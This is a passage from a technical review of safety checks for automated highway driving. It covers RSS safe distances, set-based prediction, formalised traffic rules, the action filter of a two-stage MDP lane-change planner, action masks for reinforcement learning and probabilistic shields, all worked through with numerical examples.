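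The proof relies on the front car braking harder than the rear car. After their speeds become equal, the front car stays slower than the rear car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments.

RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap is too small. The rear car may do anything during its reaction time except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the gap was safe to begin with, this response always leads to another safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the argument can be repeated indefinitely. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the rule as reducing future safety to a condition that a vehicle can check now.

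The mathematics is simple but easy to get wrong. In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane.

RSS can be very cautious. It requires a gap of 92 m behind the lorry, but the ego vehicle has only 60 m, so under RSS the situation is already dangerous and the vehicle has to brake. If the vehicle could count on braking at 8 m/s² and did not accelerate while reacting, 39 m would be enough. A vehicle can therefore break the RSS rule while still well inside the viability kernel.

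The rule also forbids letting the faster car pass and then pulling out right behind it. RSS requires 49 m between the ego vehicle and the car that has just passed, even though that car is pulling away at 8 m/s. The gap reaches 49 m about 10 s after the start of the scene. If the ego vehicle kept its speed until then, it would be only 11 m behind the lorry, so it has to slow down first and overtake later.

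### What the RSS proof takes for granted

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, a value the car behind cannot know. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source RSS library, takes 8 m/s² for b_max and 4 m/s² for the follower's braking from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. It adds that modern cars can reach 12 m/s². At 25 m/s, a front car braking at 12 m/s² raises the required gap from 78 m to 91 m. In the worst case, a follower that left only 78 m would hit it at about 10 m/s. The follower can usually brake harder than 4 m/s² in an emergency, which gives it some reserve.

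The table shows how much the result depends on such values. The first row uses the values from the example, and the other rows differ from it only as labeled.

| Assumption | Gap needed by a car at 33 m/s behind one at 25 m/s | Gap needed when both drive at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction 1 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 4 and 8 m/s² | 148 m | 78 m |
| Reaction 0.3 s | 112 m | 50 m |
| Reaction 2 s and acceleration 3.5 m/s², the values Intel suggests for other vehicles | 234 m | 146 m |
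| Front car brakes at up to 12 m/s² | 161 m | 91 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 72 m | 33 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They argue that regulators should set the values, because these define what one driver may assume about another. Intel likewise presents its numbers as suggestions open to discussion and regulation. Hasuo points to the work on IEEE 2846 as a notable attempt to bring RSS into standards. That standard, published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users.

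The sideways rule also depends on such choices. Intel considers two cars 2 m wide, each centred in a 3 m lane, with 0.5 m between the car and the lane boundary. A car must be able to drift sideways for its full reaction time of 2 s and then stop drifting within that 0.5 m. If the same limit applies to sideways acceleration and braking, it must be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change takes almost 8 s. Intel therefore suggests 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking. The car then drifts 0.4 m while reacting and 0.1 m while stopping, which uses the full 0.5 m.

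The proof also has a flaw when vehicles have different brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can allow a collision during braking if the rear vehicle has the better brakes. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at only 4 m/s², both at 25 m/s. The formula returns a safe gap of zero because the car's stopping distance is so much shorter. But if the lorry brakes while the car is still accelerating, the gap shrinks by 3 m during the reaction time and by another 4.5 m before the speeds match, so the car needs a gap of at least 7.5 m. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case, which calculates the gap when the speeds are equal.

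Even with the right parameter values, RSS guarantees only that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane with others on all sides, which cannot escape if those cars close in. RSS assumes that other drivers follow five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. If everyone followed the rules and kept to the assumed limits, there would be no crashes.

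A designer also needs a separate rule, with its own proof, for each type of situation, because RSS gives no guarantee where no rule applies. Hasuo notes that a proof is difficult even for two cars in one lane, and that the number of situations to cover is huge.

### Forbidding every place another vehicle could reach

Set-based prediction needs no separate formula for each situation. It computes all the places that another vehicle could reach, given limits on its acceleration and speed, and forbids the ego vehicle to be in any of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) gives the calculation for one vehicle. If R_i is the set of positions and speeds it could have after i time steps, then

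R_i = (A R_{i−1} ⊕ B U) ∩ X

A and B contain the equations of motion, U is the set of possible accelerations, and X contains the admissible states, such as those below a maximum speed. The sign ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The calculation starts from the vehicle's measured state. Adding the vehicle's outline to all the positions in R_i gives the area it might occupy at step i.

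Suppose the faster car in the highway scene can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². Its front bumper could be anywhere in a stretch 5 m long after 1 s, 20 m long after 2 s and 80 m long after 4 s. If the ego vehicle pulls out and keeps its speed, the front end of this stretch reaches it after exactly 2 s, so a check that covers at least the next 2 s forbids the lane change. The TTC was half a second longer because it was calculated on the assumption that the faster car would not accelerate.

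If a safety check considers everything other cars could do, any car behind the ego vehicle could accelerate into it, so a check that looks far enough ahead would forbid even staying in lane. Designers therefore exclude other drivers' illegal behaviour from the check. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this on a road with a no-passing sign, first computing everywhere a car could go and then keeping only the legal behaviour. This shrinks the forbidden area, but the guarantee no longer covers drivers who ignore the sign.

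A designer can also assume a narrower range of accelerations for other vehicles. The merging planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* uses a set of accelerations that can change over time, instead of everything the other car could physically do. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) bases its predictions on the motion observed so far. Both approaches leave the ego vehicle more room, but a driver may do something outside the predicted range.

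The same method can account for vehicles that the sensors cannot see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that any hidden area may contain a vehicle, with a range of possible positions and speeds, and computes where it could emerge. In three simulated junction scenarios, the resulting planner avoided all collisions and made reasonable progress. But *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) warns that designers have to tune such methods carefully, or the autonomous vehicle becomes so cautious that it disrupts traffic.

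A safety rule can use earlier views to rule out some hidden vehicles. If the ego vehicle saw that a side street was empty a second ago, a car can be just behind the corner now only if it could have got there unseen. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) keeps a hypothetical vehicle only if it could have stayed hidden in all the earlier frames.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, measured the drawbacks of set-based prediction. In their system, a large language model ranks possible driving actions, and a safety check tests them in order until one passes. For each action, the check computes the states that the ego vehicle could reach while avoiding the other vehicles' predicted areas. If no state is left at some step, the action fails. They simulated three highway settings, with 30 runs of 6 s in each.

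When the check assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed, between 73% and 83% of runs were collision-free, depending on the setting. With set-based prediction, all 90 runs were collision-free. The average distance driven in successful runs hardly changed in the lightest traffic, from 114.4 m to 113.6 m, but fell by 12% on a busier five-lane road, from 98.7 m to 86.4 m. The vehicle also braked abruptly without good reason more often. In the lightest traffic, it complied with the rule against such braking in an average of 16.2 of 30 steps, down from 21.7.

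Ninety short runs without a collision cannot establish a low crash rate, and the simulated drivers all followed the same standard model of human driving. The argument for safety therefore depends on the proof, which assumes limits on how other road users move. Lin and colleagues assumed accelerations of up to 12 m/s², which few cars could exceed. Such a wide limit makes the predicted areas grow quickly, and Lin and colleagues looked only 1.6 s ahead when they used set-based prediction.

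### From a traffic law to a formula

A traffic law has to be translated into a formal language before a planner can check it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The language has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", as well as "and", "or" and "not".

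Their method starts by splitting a rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. They add each exception to the premise in negated form, and break both parts down into labels that are true or false at any moment. The result has the form

always (premise ⇒ conclusion)

The rule for a safe lane change becomes "always (lane change ⇒ safe distance to the vehicle behind)". In the highway scene, the premise is true as soon as the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking. If the designer uses the RSS distance, the conclusion is false, because the gap is 20 m and the required distance is 148 m.

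The ban on overtaking on the right has more exceptions. It doesn't apply on exit or acceleration lanes, in dense traffic, or in built-up areas away from motorways. These exceptions go into the premise. The conclusion forbids a sequence in which the vehicle is first behind another vehicle, then to its right, and then in front of it.

Checking this rule requires memory, because a car to the right of another may have come from behind or may have been there all along. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, convert each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads the labels at each time step and updates its state, which records how far the forbidden sequence has progressed. The planner adds this state to the state of the MDP, so it does not need to look back at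 earlier steps.

Turning legal terms into numbers is harder than writing the formula. German law requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. A court has set the required difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars. They found no legal figure for dense traffic, so they defined dense traffic as at least eight vehicles within 20 m. The duty to keep a safe distance can also be written as more than one formula. Lin and colleagues use one similar to that of RSS, but without acceleration during the reaction time. At 25 m/s and with the braking values used above, their formula gives 64 m, while the RSS formula gives 78 m.

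Human drivers often break the formal rules. Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China, assuming a reaction time of 1 s. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in the German recording and 4% in the Chinese one. An automated vehicle that always obeys these rules will therefore drive differently from the people around it, who will sometimes put it in situations that the rules forbid.

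In simulations, Lin and colleagues combined each action with formulas for safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit, and allowed the action only if the ego vehicle could satisfy them all. In the lightest traffic, the distance driven with set-based prediction fell from 113.6 m to 85.6 m, and the share of steps in which the vehicle used emergency braking, its fallback manoeuvre, rose from 3.8% to 25.9%. Most of the simulated scenes began with the ego vehicle already too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard before it could do anything else. In another scenario, near a junction, the vehicle could not restore a safe distance without breaking the rule against unnecessary braking.

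### Measurement errors and traffic flow

The calculations so far have treated measured positions and speeds as exact, as Verbakel and colleagues did. If the designer knows how large the errors can be, the check can use the worst values within that range. For the lane change in the highway scene, if each speed may be wrong by 1 m/s and the gap by 2 m, the check uses 34 m/s for the faster car and 24 m/s for the ego vehicle. RSS then requires 161 m, and allowing for the error in the gap raises this to 163 m, compared with 148 m with exact measurements.

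A larger margin cannot help with a car that the sensors miss, because that car is not in any of the formulas. The error range is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some probability, however small, of a run of wildly wrong measurements. In their view, choosing a "worst case" that holds only most of the time hides the problem.

They raise the same objection to the physical values. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface, the slope and the curve, and on whether the brakes are hot, wet or worn. If the rear car can count on only 2 m/s² of braking instead of 4 m/s², perhaps because its tyres grip poorly, the required gap at 25 m/s grows from 78 m to 169 m. If a designer used the values for an icy hill everywhere, the car would keep such large gaps that nobody would want to use it.

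Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own strict limits. Within a category, such as a dry and level road, the designer can prove that the vehicle is safe. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has recognised the category correctly, which has to be expressed as a probability. The vehicle can keep short gaps on a dry road and lengthen them as soon as it suspects ice.

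Every extra metre between cars reduces the number a road can carry. A lane of 5 m cars travelling at 25 m/s with gaps of 78 m carries about 1,080 cars an hour. Allowing for the measurement errors above increases the gap to 91 m and reduces the flow to about 940. Intel cites a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 45 m here and a flow of 1,800 cars an hour. Other drivers are also more likely to move into large gaps, and the automated car then has to fall back again.

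In slow traffic, the difference can be even larger. At 50 km/h, the German rule of thumb gives a gap of 25 m. Intel calculates that RSS requires about 40 m if the rear car takes 2 s to react and does not accelerate in that time. If the car might accelerate at 4 m/s² before reacting, the required gap is about 80 m. Intel suggests assuming that a car will accelerate only up to the speed limit, which is reasonable as long as drivers obey it.

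### Collisions between two time steps

Many checks examine the future only at separate moments. *FloCOS* (2026), a learned method for predicting where surrounding vehicles will be, guarantees no collision "at these prediction steps" if the predicted areas contain the vehicles' true positions and the ego vehicle stays out of those areas. The guarantee does not cover the time between steps.

The time between collision checks matters most at high closing speeds. If two cars drive toward each other on a country road at 25 m/s each, their closing speed is 50 m/s, and they move 10 m relative to each other in 0.2 s. If both are 4.5 m long, they go from first contact to completely past each other in 9 m of relative motion. A check every 0.2 s could therefore miss a head-on collision in the same lane, because the cars' positions might not overlap at either the step before it or the step after.

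One remedy is to require a gap at each step that is larger than the distance the vehicles can close before the next step. At the highway scene's closing speed of 8 m/s, checking every 0.2 s adds 1.6 m to the required gap, plus a little more if the vehicles can accelerate. Checking only once a second adds at least 8 m. A more precise remedy is to compute the whole area a vehicle could sweep over between two steps, which takes more computing time but forbids less of the road.

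## Filtering the actions before the search begins

The simplest way to make a planner obey a safety rule is to apply the rule before planning starts, so that the planner searches only among the actions it permits. Verbakel and colleagues built their highway decision maker this way. They argued that hand-written rules work poorly for choosing among the permitted actions, which an MDP does well, but are needed to exclude dangerous ones because the MDP excludes none. Their decision maker therefore has a safety stage, which produces the permitted set, and an optimality stage, which picks the best action from it. Both stages must finish within the one second between decisions.

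### The safety stage, step by step

The safety stage starts from the measured positions and speeds of all vehicles. Because the vehicles keep moving during the computation, the program first predicts their positions one step ahead, assuming constant velocity, and runs all its checks on this predicted scene.

A short-term check then keeps only those of the nine actions with a TTC above 1.5 s to every other vehicle. A long-term check applies the same TTC threshold to the remaining actions and also removes a lane change if another vehicle occupies the target lane within 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle. In the published algorithm, both checks use the same TTC calculation on the same predicted scene, so the second TTC test can never remove an action that passed the first. The long-term check therefore adds only the gap rule and, despite its name, looks no further into the future. Typically, 4 to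 6 of the nine actions pass. The program marks the one with the highest TTC as the starting point for the search.

After one second in the highway scene, the lorry would be 55 m in front of the ego vehicle, and the faster car would be 12 m behind the ego vehicle in the left lane. Verbakel and colleagues do not specify how to calculate the TTC for a lane change. The values in the table are calculated as if the ego vehicle were already in the left lane and at its new speed.

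| Action | Closing speed | TTC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane, faster | 6 m/s (lorry) | 9.2 s | permitted |
| Keep lane, same speed | 5 m/s (lorry) | 11 s | permitted |
| Keep lane, slower | 4 m/s (lorry) | 13.8 s | permitted |
| Go left, faster | 7 m/s (faster car) | 1.7 s | permitted |
| Go left, same speed | 8 m/s (faster car) | 1.5 s | forbidden |
| Go left, slower | 9 m/s (faster car) | 1.3 s | forbidden |

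With the measured positions, pulling out at the same speed has a TTC of 2.5 s, which the threshold allows. The prediction reduces this to exactly 1.5 s, which is not above the threshold. Speeding up by 1 m/s while pulling out is enough to pass the filter. If the driver of the faster car then needs 1 s to react, 5 m of the gap remain, and matching the ego vehicle's speed takes braking of 4.9 m/s². If the driver needs 1.5 s, only 1.5 m remain, and no ordinary car can brake hard enough. The filter removes two of the three ways to pull out and leaves only speeding up for the search to evaluate.

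In the published design, the safety rules run first, on all nine actions, and the MDP receives only those that pass. Wang and colleagues later mistakenly wrote that the design invokes the rules only after the MDP has proposed an action, and that this may violate real-time constraints. The order matters because if a check rejects a finished proposal, the planner has to find a replacement, possibly with little time left. When the rules run first, the search can use whatever remains of the second, and every action it can return has already passed. Wang and colleagues are correct in their other criticism, that the tree search does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

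### Why safety stays in the reward

The optimality stage rounds the scene to its grid and searches it with a version of Anytime AO* that changes how the original explores. In each iteration, the search has a fixed probability of following the best actions found so far all the way down the tree. Otherwise, it picks every action at random.

The filter uses the scene predicted one second ahead, while the search starts from the measured scene. In the highway example, the faster car is therefore 12 m behind in the filter but 20 m behind in the search. Verbakel and colleagues list this as a disadvantage and expect that adding the prediction to the search would improve performance.

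The search maximises the weighted sum of the five features: speed, activity, safety (measured by TTC), lane preference and continuation of a lane change. The speed feature falls with the square of the deviation from the reference speed, so the vehicle gains nothing by exceeding it. A further linear deduction applies only when the vehicle drives below the reference speed.

Verbakel and colleagues kept the safety feature, even though every action in the permitted set has already passed the safety checks, because the planner might otherwise let safety drop as low as the constraints allow. The filter's TTC threshold is 1.5 s, so it treats a TTC of 1.6 s and a TTC of 14 s alike. When the ego vehicle approaches the lorry at 5 m/s, this threshold corresponds to a gap of 7.5 m, and a planner rewarded mainly for speed would have no incentive to slow down before that point. With the safety feature,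 slowing down or changing lanes early raises the reward.

The filter therefore sets a minimum level of safety. The weight of the safety feature can be moderate, because the penalty no longer has to rule out the worst actions by itself. Above the minimum, the planner still uses the penalty to trade safety against speed. In the highway scene, the hand-set weights determine whether it pulls out at a TTC of 1.7 s or stays behind the lorry.

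### Eight simulated scenarios

Verbakel and colleagues compared the decision maker with a manually programmed rule-based controller in eight simulated scenarios of 40 s each. All vehicles followed a bicycle model, which is more realistic than the point masses in the planner. The other vehicles stayed in their lanes and used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead.

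They measured distance travelled, the number of lane changes begun, and a safety score based on the lowest TTC to any vehicle at each moment, capped at 15 s:

safety = 15 − √(mean of (15 − TTC)²)

A higher score means safer driving, and the maximum is 15. Squaring gives low values extra weight. If the TTC is 3 s for 4 of the 40 seconds and 15 s for the rest, the score is 11.2, whereas the plain average would be 13.8. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rule-based controller first and the two-stage decision maker second.

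| Scenario | Other traffic | Safety score | Distance (m) | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | None | 15.00 / 15.00 | 778 / 778 | 0 / 0 |
| Normal overtake | A slower vehicle ahead | 12.90 / 13.13 | 778 / 780 | 2 / 2 |
| Fast overtake | A slightly slower vehicle ahead | 13.30 / 13.30 | 764 / 742 | 2 / 0 |
| Double overtake | Two slower vehicles ahead, close together | 9.92 / 11.39 | 725 / 729 | 4 / 2 |
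| Single overtake | Two slower vehicles ahead, far apart | 12.05 / 10.52 | 778 / 698 | 4 / 3 |
| No overtake | Slower vehicles ahead in both lanes | 10.03 / 11.69 | 655 / 647 | 1 / 0 |
| Overtaken | A slower vehicle ahead, a faster one in the left lane | 11.99 / 11.70 | 774 / 712 | 2 / 2 |
| Overtake interrupt | A vehicle to the right, a faster one behind | 9.35 / 12.14 | 667 / 701 | 1 / 1 |

The two-stage decision maker had a higher safety score than the rule-based controller in four scenarios, the same score in two and a lower one in two. Over all eight, it drove 2% less far and began 10 lane changes instead of 16. It often made the more sensible choice. In the double overtake, it passed both slow vehicles before returning to the right lane, while the rule-based controller also returned between them. In the overtake interrupt, it sped up beyond its preferred 16.7 m/s to get out of the faster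 vehicle's way, while the rule-based controller held its speed and forced that vehicle to brake sharply.

In the single overtake and overtaken scenarios, the two-stage decision maker scored lower on safety and covered less distance than the rule-based controller. It covered 80 m less in the single overtake, and its three lane changes suggest that it was still in the left lane when the run ended. The overtaken scenario resembles the running highway scene, and the sensible behaviour is to wait for the faster vehicle to pass before overtaking. In this scenario, the two-stage decision maker covered 62 m less and scored 0.29 lower on safety. Verbakel and colleagues do not analyse either result.

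The experiment did not include an MDP without the filter. The rule-based controller differs from the two-stage design in everything, including how it chooses among safe actions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the search. The filter alone might have produced the same scores. A run without it would have shown how often the MDP picks forbidden actions, the problem the design is meant to solve.

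The results also don't show whether the TTC stayed above 1.5 s, because the score averages over the whole run and the table gives no minimum TTC. An otherwise perfect run with one second at a TTC of 0.5 s would score 12.7, higher than the two-stage decision maker scored in five of the eight scenarios.

The tests also covered little more than five minutes of driving per controller, with at most two other vehicles and average speeds no higher than 19.5 m/s (70 km/h). The simulation could not measure computing time, so the search ran for a fixed number of iterations, and it is unknown how good its decisions would be after one real second. Verbakel and colleagues call for richer scenarios and a comparison with human drivers.

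### Where the guarantee ends

Verbakel and colleagues aimed to find an action that guarantees a minimum level of safety at each moment. If the measurements are correct and the other vehicles hold their speed and heading, the filter ensures that the chosen action starts with a time to collision (TTC) above 1.5 s, but not that a safe action will exist a second later.

The decision maker can reduce speed by only 1 m/s per decision, or about 1 m/s². To avoid a slower vehicle ahead by braking at that rate, it needs Δv²/2 metres, where Δv is the closing speed. The TTC threshold leaves it 1.5Δv metres. Braking is therefore sufficient only if

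Δv²/2 ≤ 1.5Δv, which means Δv ≤ 3 m/s

The ego vehicle closes on the lorry at 5 m/s, so it would need 12.5 m, but the threshold leaves only 7.5 m. If traffic in the left lane prevents a lane change, the filter can keep allowing the current speed until none of the decision maker's own actions can avoid a collision. Another system would then have to brake harder.

If no action passes, the vehicle apparently keeps its lane and speed. The algorithm sets this as the default before it runs any checks and specifies no other action for an empty permitted set. With a stationary queue ahead in both lanes, this is the worst response available. In the earlier example, the vehicle would hit the queue at 25 m/s instead of about 12 m/s. A fallback needs to be safer than the actions that failed the check, which usually include keeping speed.

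The filter also applies only to the first action of a plan. For later actions, the search checks only whether there is a lane on the side the car would move to. A plan can therefore have a high value because of a lane change that the filter will forbid a second later.

The gap rule is meant to catch vehicles alongside, which the TTC misses, but it counts a vehicle only if its position is level with or ahead of the ego vehicle's. Read literally, both tests would therefore permit a lane change into a car alongside whose centre is 1 m behind the ego vehicle's.

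The same rule can be strict where there is little danger. Suppose the ego vehicle in the highway scene lets the faster car pass, and both are 4.5 m long. The rule forbids the ego vehicle from pulling out behind the car until the car is 30 m ahead, measured between their centres. This takes 6.8 s, even though the car is pulling away at 8 m/s. By then, the ego vehicle has closed to within 26 m of the lorry.

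The published algorithm also seems to contain a misprint. The second loop adds an action to the final set only if it is a lane change to the left or to the right, which excludes all lane-keeping actions. In the highway scene, the only permitted action would then be to speed up and pull out in front of the faster car. The simulated vehicle cannot have used this version, because in the fast overtake scenario it stayed in its lane and slowed down even though the left lane was free. A correct implementation needs a third condition that admits lane-keeping actions with a sufficient TTC.

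### Action masks for learned drivers

In reinforcement learning, this kind of filter is called *action masking*. A neural network rates the possible actions, a mask removes the forbidden ones, and the vehicle chooses from the rest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that, for discrete actions, the program usually runs the safety check on every action in the current state. Other methods let the network choose an unsafe action and then correct it.

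Lane-change planners used masking before the two-stage decision maker appeared. *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) combined formal safety verification with a deep Q-network, which estimates the action value Q(s, a) for each action. The network received only 13 numbers describing the scene. It learned to change lanes on simulated highways without causing collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based agent. *DRNet* (2023) uses prior knowledge to restrict the actions before choosing the one with the highest value. If the vehicle is in the leftmost lane and approaching another vehicle fast, the mask removes "change left" and "accelerate", which leaves three of the five actions.

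A masked learner can avoid one weakness of the two-stage design. To update Q(s, a), a deep Q-network compares its estimate with a target value, which includes the best action in the next state s′. With masking, the maximum covers only permitted actions:

target = r + γ max over permitted a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The learned values therefore account for the mask also applying at later steps. In their tree, Verbakel and colleagues take the same maximum over every action for which a lane exists.

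Masking can also speed up learning, since the vehicle spends less time on actions that end in a crash. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, trained vehicles on 5.1 hours of recorded German motorway traffic. With a mask based on set-based prediction, the vehicles caused no collisions in training or in use. Training took three million steps without the mask and converged faster with it. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same pattern across mobile robots, driving and traffic-signal control. It lists probabilistic safety guarantees among the open questions.

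Several of these systems also have a better fallback when no action is permitted. Krasowski and colleagues switch to a verified form of adaptive cruise control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) studied a car turning at a junction without signals, which could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. They predicted the paths of all vehicles until the turn was complete, with margins that grew over time, and masked any acceleration that led to an overlap. If none remained, the car waited. Their trained policies had no collisions in simulation, on the assumption that other drivers behave within a known range and are not hostile. Waiting works as a fallback here because the car is already stationary, which is not the case on a motorway.

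### Hand-written masks in 2026

Designers still write masks by hand. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) trained connected vehicles to find each other in traffic and drive in close groups. Their mask lets a vehicle change lanes only if its TTC to the vehicles in the target lane is above 2.5 s. In the highway scene, with no prediction step, the TTC for pulling out is exactly 2.5 s, so this mask forbids it. A second rule prevents two connected vehicles from moving into the same gap at the same time.

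Mu and colleagues tested every method on the same 100 starting situations for each share of connected vehicles. A test of that size can miss fairly frequent crashes, because a policy that crashes in 2% of episodes has a 13% chance of completing 100 without a crash. Like every TTC rule, the mask also fails to stop a vehicle from cutting in just ahead of another travelling at the same speed.

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, wrote a more detailed mask for a 44-tonne lorry that takes 4 s to change lanes. It checks three gaps: to the vehicle ahead in the present lane until the lorry has left it, to the vehicle ahead in the target lane on entry and at the end of the manoeuvre, and to the vehicle behind in the target lane on entry. Each gap must be at least

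s_min = s₀ + Tv + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle, Δv is its speed minus that of the front vehicle, s₀ is the gap at standstill, T is a time headway, a is the maximum acceleration and b is comfortable braking. With illustrative values of s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the faster car in the highway scene would need to be 128 m behind the ego vehicle. It is 20 m behind, so the mask forbids pulling out. Unlike the gap rule of Verbakel and colleagues, this mask covers the road behind and accounts for speed.

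However, the printed formula can require too little distance when the front vehicle is faster, because Δv is then negative and the last term reduces the result. For an ego vehicle at 25 m/s behind a car at 33 m/s, the same values give −44 m, so the test passes no matter how close that car is. Mu and colleagues model human drivers with a version of the formula that never falls below s₀. A mask needs a similar lower limit, and the software of Pathare and colleagues may well include one.

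Like the two-stage decision maker, both systems from 2026 keep safety in the reward. Mu and colleagues deduct points for a time to collision below 2 s and more for one below 1 s. Pathare and colleagues set the collision penalty at 1,000 euros and the reward for completing a 3 km trip at 4.41 euros, so one crash cancels the revenue from about 227 trips. Their mask applies only to lane changes, and a separate controller keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead.

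Pathare and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the 2020 study, training the same system with and without the mask for 500,000 steps each. Both versions included the collision penalty. Without the mask, they found fewer collision-free policies among those offering the best trade-offs between energy and driver costs. The remaining policies with high success rates also cost more to run. This suggests that a hand-written filter can help even when there is already a large penalty, at least within a limited amount of training. However, the safety test was weak, because a policy counted as collision-free if it completed five episodes without a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten would pass that test 59% of the time.

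## Computing the permitted actions from a formal model

A TTC threshold tests the scene only one step ahead, so the designer has to guess how much room the vehicle will need after that. A *shield* replaces this guess with a calculation. The designer defines which states are unsafe and how the traffic may move. A program then computes the probability, for every state and action, that the vehicle stays safe if it makes the best choices afterwards. The permitted set contains the actions for which this probability is high enough.

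### From a requirement to a table of actions

The designer writes the safety requirement as a formula in the temporal logic also used for traffic rules. The simplest formula is "always not collision". *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) uses "not collision until goal" for a car turning left at a junction without signals. The designer then models the traffic as an MDP without rewards, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

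Let p_k(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe for the next k steps after taking action a in state s. Set p_0(s) to 1 for every safe state, and keep p at 0 for every collision state. For the other states, the program repeats

p_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) p_{k−1}(s′), with p_k(s) = max over a of p_k(s, a)

until the values stop changing or k reaches a chosen lookahead. This is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting. The shield permits action a in state s if p(s, a) exceeds a threshold λ.

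A three-state model is small enough to solve by hand. In the first state, the ego vehicle is behind a lorry with a faster car approaching in the left lane. In the second, it has pulled out in front of that car. In the third, it has crashed. If it pulls out and avoids a crash, it passes the lorry and later comes up behind another one. The probabilities are invented.

| State | Action | What follows | Safe for 1 step | Safe for 2 or more steps |
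|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry | Wait | Still behind the lorry | 1 | 1 |
| Behind the lorry | Pull out | In front of the faster car | 1 | 0.999 |
| In front of the faster car | Hold speed | Crash with probability 0.01, otherwise behind the next lorry | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| In front of the faster car | Speed up | Crash with probability 0.001, otherwise behind the next lorry | 0.999 | 0.999 |

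With a lookahead of one step, pulling out appears risk-free, because the crash can only happen a step later. With two steps, the value of pulling out drops to 0.999, the best the vehicle can achieve once it is in front of the faster car. Looking further ahead doesn't change this value, because the vehicle can always wait behind the next lorry. A threshold of 0.9999 therefore permits only waiting, while 0.995 also permits pulling out, after which the vehicle must speed up.

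No action meets the stricter threshold once the vehicle is in front of the faster car. Bouton and colleagues then use the action with the highest probability of staying safe, which in this case is speeding up. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) permit every action within 0.01 of the safest one. In this example, that margin would also allow holding speed, which is ten times as likely as speeding up to cause a crash.

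### Zero risk or a small risk

An absolute shield permits only actions with a safety probability of exactly 1. With unlimited lookahead, the states that have such an action form the viability kernel of the model. The designer needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The permitted actions keep the vehicle inside the kernel, so the guarantee covers the whole journey. However, the shield forbids an action if it has even one very unlikely transition to a crash.

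A probabilistic shield allows a small risk by setting λ below 1. Some versions compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the safest action has a 75% chance of avoiding harm. A fixed threshold of 0.6 permits actions with at least a 60% chance. A relative threshold of 0.6 permits actions with at least 0.6 times the safest action's chance, or 45%. The relative version always permits at least one action, but it allows the most risk in situations that are already dangerous.

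### Small risks add up over a journey

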